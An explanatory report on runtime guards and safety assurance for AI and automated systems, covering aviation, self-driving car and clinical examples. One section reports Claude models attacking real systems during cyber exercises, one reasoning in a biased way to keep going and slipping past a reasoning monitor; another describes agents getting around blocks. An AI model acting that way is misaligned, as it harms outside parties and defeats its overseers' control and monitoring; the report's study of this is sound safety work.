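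Suppose engineers test a system for *n* hours, see no failures and know nothing else about it. If they began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*n* / (*n* + *t*).

After *t* hours of testing without failure, the chance that a system runs another *n* hours without failure is one half when *t* equals *n*. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. After a more realistic test of 10,000 hours, the chance of a billion failure-free hours is about 1 in 100,000.

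Even these figures assume that the engineers judge every test result correctly and, like any inference from tests, that real use resembles the tests.

Airliners nevertheless achieve very low failure rates, because engineers also examine how each critical system works and why it should contain no faults. If this makes them 95% confident that a system has no faults, then according to Bloomfield and Rushby, *n* hours without failure justify expecting another 10*n* hours without failure. The chance of this is at least 96%, even if any faults have the failure rate that makes the chance lowest, compared with 1 in 11 under the formula above. Nearly all of the 96% comes from examining the design, since a system that is 95% likely to be faultless has at least a 95% chance of never failing, even without testing.

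The engineers can also spread the task over time. In the first year, with few aircraft in service, they might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of operation. That takes 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. Experience from the first year then supports confidence in the second, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby report an objection from Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars. Koopman accepts the method when engineers start with justified confidence in the design, but not when they rely only on tests and accumulating experience. He also points out that early users bear more of the risk.

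This calculation can't use the 95% for a large neural network, because nobody can examine the network's design in the same way. Its developers have to use the first formula, and each update to the network weakens the case for relying on past experience.

Self-driving cars show how slowly evidence about fatal accidents accumulates. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (December 2025) reports that the company's cars had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. The United States has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles driven, or about one per 100 million. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of covering Waymo's distance without a fatal accident. Minor crashes are much more common, so researchers can measure their rate sooner, but a low rate of minor crashes does not prove that the rate of deaths is low.

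### Fences and shutdowns

Guards help with this problem because engineers can examine a small guard even if they cannot examine the system it checks. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a specified block of airspace. The guard gets the drone's position from a conventional navigation system and compares it with the boundary. If the drone strays outside, a conventional guidance system overrides the AI and steers the drone back.

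This guard's local model is a single position, and its domain model is the engineers' description of how the aircraft responds to its controls. Steering back inside is nearly always possible and safe. The AI can misidentify everything its cameras show without taking the drone over the boundary. But the guard doesn't protect anyone inside the block, so the operator has to keep people and other aircraft out of it.

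Bloomfield and Rushby suggest choosing tasks that a guard can handle. For instance, a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track needs a much simpler guard than one that shares the road. They suggest that engineers could assure such designs, but do not report an accident record for them.

Nuclear power stations have used assured guards for much longer. A station's shutdown system monitors safety parameters and shuts the plant down when one goes outside its limit. The system needs accurate readings and correct limits, but no information about how to run the plant efficiently. Shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, so operators add other protective systems that act first.

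Shutting down is also not always enough. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a complete shutdown can require expert operators as well as automatic equipment, citing the accident at Fukushima. The reactors running there stopped automatically after the 2011 earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the tsunami disabled the power supply for cooling it. The shutdown worked as designed, but it left the plant safe only as long as the cooling worked.

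### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has a public record of saving lives, takes control of a fast jet just before it would hit the ground and pulls it up. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted under high acceleration, lost their sense of direction or concentrated too hard on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

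The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The pages probably date from different times, since an earlier count from the laboratory was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots.

The guard's domain model covers how the aircraft can manoeuvre and where the terrain lies, and its local model covers the aircraft's position and motion. It does not need to represent the pilot's condition, because the aircraft's path meets the ground in the same place, and the same manoeuvre prevents the crash, whether the pilot has fainted or is staring at a target. Both the model and the manoeuvre are unusually dependable, because terrain does not move and there is normally free air above it.

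According to *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, a page from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the system worked on a prototype F-16 in the mid-1980s. But on-board data storage was not good enough to provide the map it needed on operational aircraft, and the Air Force adopted the system nearly 30 years after its development.

False alarms would be a serious problem in a fighter, because pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command's design rules therefore include activating the system only when necessary. In one of the first saves, a pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. Amy Burns, who managed the programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system activated "at the very last possible second". Only an accurate model allows such a late intervention, just as a brake guard with an uncertain estimate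 of the road surface has to brake early.

The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The recorded saves are strong evidence that the system works, but only weak evidence of how well it works. They cannot confirm the 98% figure because the count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and pull-ups that nobody needed. Counting a save also requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, though this is hard to doubt when the pilot was unconscious.

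Avoiding other aircraft is harder because a stored map cannot show where they are. The Air Force Research Laboratory's team built a separate system to do this and then combined it with the map-based one.

### A pedestrian the car never identified

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows how the software classified her.

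| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
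| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. Whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded the previous positions. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. The woman was walking across the lanes, so every prediction was wrong until she was in front of the car.

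The local model therefore contained an object in about the right place but with the wrong motion. The domain model also left out pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensor data particularly poor and note that developers now use better methods, although nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it expected the human operator to take over in a real emergency. But the car gave the operator no warning when the delay began.

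After that one second, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

One other layer that might have helped was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB, this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

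That simulation is encouraging, but its assumptions were favorable. Volvo ran it and assumed perfect sensors and a woman walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the NTSB describes the pedestrian braking as effective. Still, the result makes it likely that a simpler guard with its own model of the road would have prevented the death or at least made the impact much slower.

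The other layer was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars. A human guard also needs a current model of the immediate surroundings, and she did not have one when she needed to intervene.

### A false reading on the 737 MAX

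Uber's designers delayed the brakes to protect against false alarms, but Boeing's engineers gave MCAS, an automatic function on the 737 MAX, very little protection against them. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large. MCAS worked like a guard because it monitored the aircraft and intervened without a command from the pilots. It was not strictly a guard, since it was part of a system for improving how the aircraft handled at certain speeds and angles, as the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) explains.

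MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. Mechanics fitted a replacement sensor the day before Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018. The replacement's readings were wrong by 21 degrees and nobody noticed, according to Keneally (2019) in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*. Because of this error, MCAS responded to a dangerous angle that did not exist.

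The FAA's review (2020) describes how one false reading of the angle of attack made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could counter MCAS with a switch that adjusts the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its position, so several pushes could move it too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with their main controls.

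The Lion Air pilots lost control after 24 rounds of this, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. All 189 people on board died. As an interim measure, the FAA required crews to follow a revised emergency procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. Just over four months after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators again attributed the loss of control to a false reading from a single sensor.

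Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but switching MCAS off is safe either way because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The new software also lets MCAS push the nose down only once for each high reading, and limits the push so that the pilots always keep enough control. Even if both sensors gave the same false reading, it should do much less damage.

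The Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the accident, so the sensor was not solely to blame. One factor was Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The investigator Nurcahyo Utomo, quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), thought the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. The FAA found that an alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display, although the alert was meant to be standard. It also concluded that safe flight must not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure.

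### When caution blocks the road

Stopping and asking for help seems to be an equally simple safe action for a car on an ordinary street. A power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed that this can cause problems when hundreds of cars do it on the same evening.

Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

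A queue like this can get worse suddenly. Suppose 20 employees each answer two requests a minute, or 2,400 an hour in total. At 2,000 requests an hour, the cars hardly wait. At 3,000, the backlog grows by 600 every hour, and a car that joins after the first hour waits 15 minutes. The confirmation check works well if cars need help at different times, but the power cut made many need it at once. According to the analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, some stalled robotaxis also blocked others, and a company may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car as independent.

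Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, but cautioned that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The cars usually got through, but some stops had serious effects. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the company's hotline, mostly on hold.

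The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA warned that this count was incomplete because staff had put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also said that it was hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Waymo had treated the detailed data on its stops as confidential, so the city could not check where they happened or how long they lasted.

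Waymo introduced the confirmation checks out of caution, when its service was much smaller. It has since added a way to mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. This improves the cars' local model, because information about the wider power cut gives a car less reason to check whether it has misread a particular traffic light.

BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in May 2026 because their software could attempt to drive through flooded roads. A flood swept one empty car into a creek. The same fleet had also waited at junctions with dark traffic lights when it could have crossed. No single level of caution would have prevented both failures, because the cars needed to distinguish a dark traffic light from a flood.

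Stopping can also endanger passengers if the car stops where other drivers don't expect it. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted one evening because of what the police called a "system malfunction". Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. Nobody was hurt. The police did not explain the malfunction, so it is unclear whether the cars stopped as a deliberate precaution or lost the ability to drive.

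### A test environment connected to the internet

Software can also have a false model of where it is. To test whether its Claude models could carry out cyberattacks, Anthropic gives them exercises in which they must retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems during these exercises.

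The main output constraint was isolation. An outside company had built the exercises, and the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The setup therefore failed to isolate the model and also gave it a false description of its situation. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, which is standard for these tests. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

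An accurate internal model could still have prevented the harm, because there was plenty of evidence that the systems were real. The models dealt with it in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this, and its actions affected real computers outside the test.
- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica. It later recognised the mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise, however, the model usually continued.
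- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched that of the fictional target.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has not yet examined as closely.

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures and to models that believed they were attacking simulated targets. It withdrew that explanation in the September assessment. Researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much as before, and stopped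 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified continuing.

The effect of a better internal model would probably have depended on which facts it corrected. The wrapper gave Mythos 5 a false account of its situation, but correcting that account did not reliably change what the model did. Opus 4.7 had the central fact right and attacked anyway. It did not know whether anyone had authorised the attack, and it proceeded much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had.

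Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A second kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. That monitor took its local model from the system it was checking, as a kidney check would if it took the patient's eGFR from the language model.

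These incidents do not give a reliable rate of harm. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and the four incidents together involved seven runs. Dividing seven by 141,006 gives about 1 in 20,000, but the first search missed a set of relevant runs, including the fourth incident. More importantly, the total mixes very different exercises, so the ratio does not show how often a model causes harm once its isolation has failed and its task leads it outside, which is what a hospital or a bank would want to know.

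Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise to measure how often models took severely harmful actions. Mythos 5 did so in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was correct. These rates describe behaviour inside a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about applying them to real systems.

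## How layered designs divide responsibility

In several of these accidents, a second layer did not help because someone had switched it off or it relied on the same false information as the first. Engineers who add layers must therefore decide what each one is responsible for and where it gets its information.

### Eight ways to guard an AI system

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures for a system such as a self-driving car. In all of them, AI perception software turns sensor data into a local model, and AI action software uses that model to decide what to do. The designs differ in their guards. A *backup guard* is conventional software with its own simple source of information, such as a radar connected to the brakes. An *action guard* checks each planned action against a local model that AI software has built.

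| What the engineers add to the AI | Can they assure the result? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| A backup guard | Yes, for the hazards it covers |
| An action guard that uses the AI's own local model | No |
| An action guard that uses the AI's own local model, and a backup guard | Yes, because of the backup |
| An action guard with a separate local model from different AI perception software | No |
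| An action guard with one local model that two different AI perception systems build together | Weakly |
| An action guard with a jointly built local model, and a backup guard | Yes, because of the backup |
| An action guard with a jointly built local model, several backup guards for different conditions, and a detector that selects the right one | Yes, because of the backups |

Suppose the perception software misses one in 10,000 of the pedestrians who step into the car's path. An action guard that uses the same local model will approve driving on in those cases, even if engineers have proved its calculations correct. Better guard logic cannot bring the failure rate below one in 10,000. To do that, the engineers would have to assure the perception software, and they added the guard to avoid that work.

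The guard is still worth having, because it catches cases in which the car has registered the pedestrian and plans a bad manoeuvre anyway.

A guard with its own perception software may still overlook the same pedestrians as the system it guards. If each overlooks one pedestrian in 10,000 and they fail independently, both will overlook only one in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody has a feasible way to confirm such independence, since some situations are hard for any perception system, such as when another car has thrown a pedestrian under the wheels. If just one pedestrian in 100,000 is so hard to recognise that both systems fail, the combined failure rate is at least a thousand times higher than one in 100 million.

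Two separate local models will also sometimes disagree, and a guard that intervenes at every disagreement will raise many false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a single local model that both perception systems contribute to. They think this justifies modest confidence, which is too little for a car but enough for a middle layer.

A middle layer is useful because backup guards are crude. In one example, a car's main system identifies a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it. The backup detects only an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. A middle layer that also can't identify the obstruction, but detects it earlier, could change lanes so that the backup never has to act.

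Backup guards also leave gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and had no effect on sideways collisions at intersections. Using several backup guards could narrow the gaps. For instance, radar and emergency braking suit dense traffic, while a car on a highway does better to look further ahead with cameras and reduce speed. The detector that chooses between these guards also has to be assured, but it only has to recognise that the car is on a highway, which is much easier than recognising everything on the road.

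In a system built on a language model, the same network interprets the situation and chooses the action. Asking that network to double-check its own metformin order is like adding an action guard that shares the local model. A kidney-function check that reads the laboratory's database is closer to a backup guard.

### Four questions about each requirement

No single layer can handle everything a clinic requires of a prescribing assistant, so engineers have to allocate the requirements one by one. The theorems and experiments suggest four questions to ask about each:

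1. Can someone state the requirement precisely enough for a program to test it?
2. Do the output and the clinic's trusted records contain the facts that the test needs?
3. Does the guard get those facts from an accurate, current source that doesn't depend on the model?
4. If the guard blocks the output, is there something safe to do instead?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, a symbolic check can enforce the requirement no matter how poor the model is. When a requirement is too vague for a program to test, as with many of the common-sense rules in the airline benchmark, a neural guardrail or a person has to judge whether an output meets it.

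A record can contain the necessary test result and still be wrong because the result is out of date, as with the ten-month-old eGFR. The clinic could require a result from the past three months. That would catch more patients whose kidneys are slowly failing, but it would mean more blood tests and would still miss a patient whose kidneys were injured by a contrast scan last week.

Whether it is safe to block an order depends on the drug. A patient with type 2 diabetes can usually wait a day for a doctor to review a metformin order, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin can become dangerously ill in about that time. A guard that holds doubtful insulin orders overnight could therefore cause the kind of harm it was built to prevent, so it would need a clinician on call to review them.

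The table applies the questions to the metformin assistant.

| Requirement | Can a program test it? | Are the facts on record? | Does the guard have its own accurate source? | Is there a safe fallback? | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order states a known drug, dose, unit and frequency | Yes | Yes, in the order | It needs only a drug list | Return the draft | Symbolic check |
| The patient gets at most 2,550 mg of metformin a day | Yes | Yes, if all prescriptions are on file | Prescription database | Hold the order | Symbolic check |
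| No metformin with an eGFR below 30 | Yes | Yes | Laboratory database, if the result is recent | Hold the order and alert a clinician | Symbolic check |
| No metformin after a contrast scan until a new eGFR result | Yes | Only for recorded scans | Not for scans elsewhere | Hold the order and retest | Symbolic check for recorded scans; the model asks about others |
| Advice agrees with the current drug label | Partly | Yes, in the label | Official label database | Show the label itself | Retrieval, then a neural guardrail that compares the two |
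| The patient does not drink heavily | Partly | Perhaps, in written notes | Often not | Ask the patient | Neural guardrail flags the notes; a clinician asks |
| With an eGFR of 30 to 45, the benefit outweighs the risk | No | In part | In part | Send it for review | Clinician, with a summary from the model |
| The patient gets a suitable treatment | No | In part | No | No, since going untreated is also harmful | The model proposes; a clinician decides |

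Even the simple rows depend on some pharmacology. Several combination tablets contain metformin and another diabetes drug, so a program that adds up the daily metformin dose has to identify which products to count.

The clinician appears in the rows that nobody can reduce to a rule, but is not a fully reliable check. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. A person can also keep a false local model despite good evidence against it. In 1989 the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 broke a fan blade, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots were used to earlier 737s, in which cabin air came through the right engine, so they concluded that the right engine was on fire and shut it down, although several instruments correctly indicated the left one. The damaged left engine later failed, and 47 people died.

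Bloomfield and Rushby infer that an AI assistant should work out what its human partner mistakenly believes and point out the evidence against it. In the clinic, an alert that reads "eGFR 52, ten months old, no result since" would be more useful than "please review".

### What stays with the model

A symbolic check works only after someone or something has put the situation in a form it can read. If the patient writes "they put dye in me at the other hospital", the model has to recognise a contrast scan before any rule about scans can apply. The model also has to understand its own role. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a language model that rewrites a text and cannot tell whether it is helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. The words it receives may be identical in both cases.

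The model also chooses among the permitted actions. After the kidney check blocks metformin, the assistant has to propose another diabetes drug, and some of these drugs need a lower dose in a patient with failing kidneys. The clinic could write a rule for each of those doses.

Recognising the unfamiliar is harder to delegate, because engineers can only write rules for dangers they have thought of. They could add a rule after every failure, but how well that works depends on how many different faults exist. In an example Bloomfield and Rushby borrow from Philip Koopman, one system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those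 in the second. Fixing every fault they have seen would make the first system nearly perfect but leave the second about 99% as dangerous as before.

A system can detect something unfamiliar, even without a rule for it, by comparing its predictions with its observations. Suppose a self-driving car is tracking a vehicle ahead, and the vehicle suddenly disappears. Vehicles don't vanish, so the large prediction error suggests that the local model is missing something, perhaps a white truck that the cameras cannot distinguish from the clouds. The car can add a possible truck to its local model and change lanes as a precaution. Bloomfield and Rushby find this design attractive, though they expect only modest assurance from it. The design also depends on a domain model good enough to predict that the vehicle would still be there.

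The model and the wrapper can share the work of abstaining. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *H* the harm from a wrong answer and *B* the benefit of a correct one. If abstaining costs nothing, the system should answer only when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the limit on *p*, the probability that the answer is wrong, is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The wrapper can enforce this limit perfectly, but *p* usually has to come from the model. If the model estimates 2% when the true figure is 20%, its answers will pass the check and do more harm than good on average.

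### Accepting a block

A capable model may also find a way around a guard. If the kidney check looks for the word "metformin", a blocked assistant could prescribe a combination tablet by its brand name, or leave the order form and write to the pharmacy. In the airline and car experiments, blocked agents often went on to complete their tasks in a permitted way, which is what engineers want. The purpose of a rule determines whether an alternative is permitted or an evasion, so a model that does not understand the purpose may evade the rule by accident. An error message that reads "no metformin in any product, because the patient's kidneys cannot clear it" would help more than "order rejected".

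In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. A model must fail a task if completing it would break the code, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the draft forbids models to expand their own access, bypass restrictions in their environment, hide traces of their actions from auditors or continue after their authorisation expires. They must also accept interruption, correction and shutdown. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that the code treats any violation as a failure, to address the worry that AI systems will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

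Microsoft has not trained its current models on the draft code, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. If trainers score a model on completed tasks and do not notice that it evaded a check, the training will reward the evasion regardless of the code's rules. So the code needs good monitoring to have its intended effect.

A wrapper can enforce some of these duties by itself. It can give the assistant an account that cannot edit laboratory results, cancel that account's access when the authorisation expires, and keep its logs where the model cannot alter them. Engineers then rely on the model's restraint only for workarounds they did not foresee.

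### Putting the world model in the safeguard

Some researchers want to give the safeguard itself a much richer model, so that it can judge actions that no rule covers. However, Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution or later updates.

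*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that safety depends on what would happen if conditions changed, which a model may not learn from correlations. For example, patients who take metformin probably have healthier kidneys than other patients with diabetes, partly because doctors stop the drug when the kidneys fail. A model trained on clinic records to predict kidney function could predict it accurately and still wrongly imply that metformin protects the kidneys.

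An error can do more harm when many products rely on the same model. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* warns that an error in a learned environment can spread to every system trained in it and every certificate based on it. It recommends validating the environment for each intended use before anyone relies on it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes the most formal design, which has three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its environment, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can omit details, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more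 outcomes than can really occur. The design generalises the shield by using richer models and allowing guarantees that may be probabilities.

The car approaching the cliff shows how a small checker can verify such a guarantee. Let *d* be the distance to the edge, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration under full braking, and define

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

The car can stop in time as long as *h* is not negative. Under full braking, *d* falls at the rate *v* and *v* falls at the rate *a*, so *h* changes at the rate −*v* + *v* = 0. A guard that brakes as soon as *h* reaches zero therefore keeps it at zero until the car stops. A function like *h* is called a *certificate*. People may be unable to find one by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI system could search for one and a simple program could check it.

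The main objection is that the proof covers only the world model. If the wet road allows only half the assumed deceleration, *h* falls at the rate *v*/2 during braking, and the car goes over the edge even though its certificate is valid. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". One reply is to watch for such discrepancies. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, includes monitoring that compares new observations with the mathematical model and reports anomalies. Another is to learn the world model in a form that a program can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond* (2026) cites work in which researchers could measure the error of a learned abstraction. Both replies help, but monitoring may detect the wet road too late, and a measured error is informative only about conditions like those in the data.

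ARIA, a British public research agency, has funded this approach since mid-2024. It originally hoped to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 it stopped selecting teams to develop specialised AI for this work, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part of the programme as cancelled. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

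ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and will focus first on cybersecurity. These changes don't refute the original idea, and ARIA still hopes to extend the programme to energy grids and clinical trial design. But starting with software postpones the hardest part, because a verifier can read all of a firewall's code but can't inspect a patient as completely.

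Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain the available data, weigh them by how well the evidence supports them, and answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

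Keeping several theories matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 51 metres from the cliff, and its agent proposes to wait another second before braking. That would leave 31 metres to stop, enough on a dry road but not on a wet one. A guard that used only the most likely theory, a dry road, would allow the delay. A guard that also gave the wet road a probability of 5% would estimate a 5% chance of a fatal accident and brake at once. In the clinic, a similar safeguard would have no information about the unrecorded scan, but it could account for how often a ten-month-old eGFR is wrong and request a new test.

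However, these probabilities would come from a large neural network, so the safeguard would be as hard to assure as the agent. If the network's theories did not include ice, it could be confident and wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that more computing power should bring its estimates closer to the correct probabilities, and that a system without goals has no motive to deceive. This reasonably answers worries about poor calculation and deception, but it does less to show that the theories include the truth. The predictive guardrails in the office experiments also often missed risky actions.

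**Objective-driven AI.** Yann LeCun's proposal, which began with *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), puts the agent and the safeguard in one system. The agent uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible plans. A cost module scores each result, and the agent carries out the plan with the lowest cost. Engineers would permanently build in some costs as guardrails, such as a very high cost for hitting a person. LeCun argues that users could not persuade such a system to ignore its guardrails, because it could not act without satisfying those guardrails.

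The guardrail costs apply to predictions from the agent's own world model, so the design resembles an action guard that shares the local model. Planning can make the problem worse. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 plans, ten of which are fast and dangerous, and its world model classifies every plan correctly except one of the dangerous ones. The model is 99.9% accurate, but the agent may choose the misclassified plan because it looks both fast and safe.

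LeCun's supporters can reply that the agent replans as it acts, so it can detect when events differ from its predictions. Bloomfield and Rushby note that LeCun's architecture shares some features with the design that uses prediction errors to correct its local model. Engineers could also add a penalty for uncertainty, or a backup guard with its own sensors. A backup guard would make the strongest case for safety, but most of the assurance would then come from outside the world model.

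### What standards require of runtime guards

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers the basic arrangement, describing how to limit the behaviour of an aircraft system that contains a function too complex for ordinary certification. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision covers aircraft more generally. A safety monitor watches the aircraft's state, and a switch transfers control from the complex function to a simpler recovery function when the aircraft approaches a limit. Engineers have to assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function by conventional means, but not the complex function. They also have to make sure the monitor's inputs are good enough, which is where the 737 MAX failed.

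UL 4600, a standard for evaluating self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products (third edition, 2023), requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe a particular guard or a maximum accident rate. A company that relies on a runtime guard has to justify that reliance in the safety case.

UL 4600 also has extensive requirements for *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians, partly because it stays at least one metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, it may have a dirty sensor, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong. Engineers can learn of either problem before anyone is hurt.

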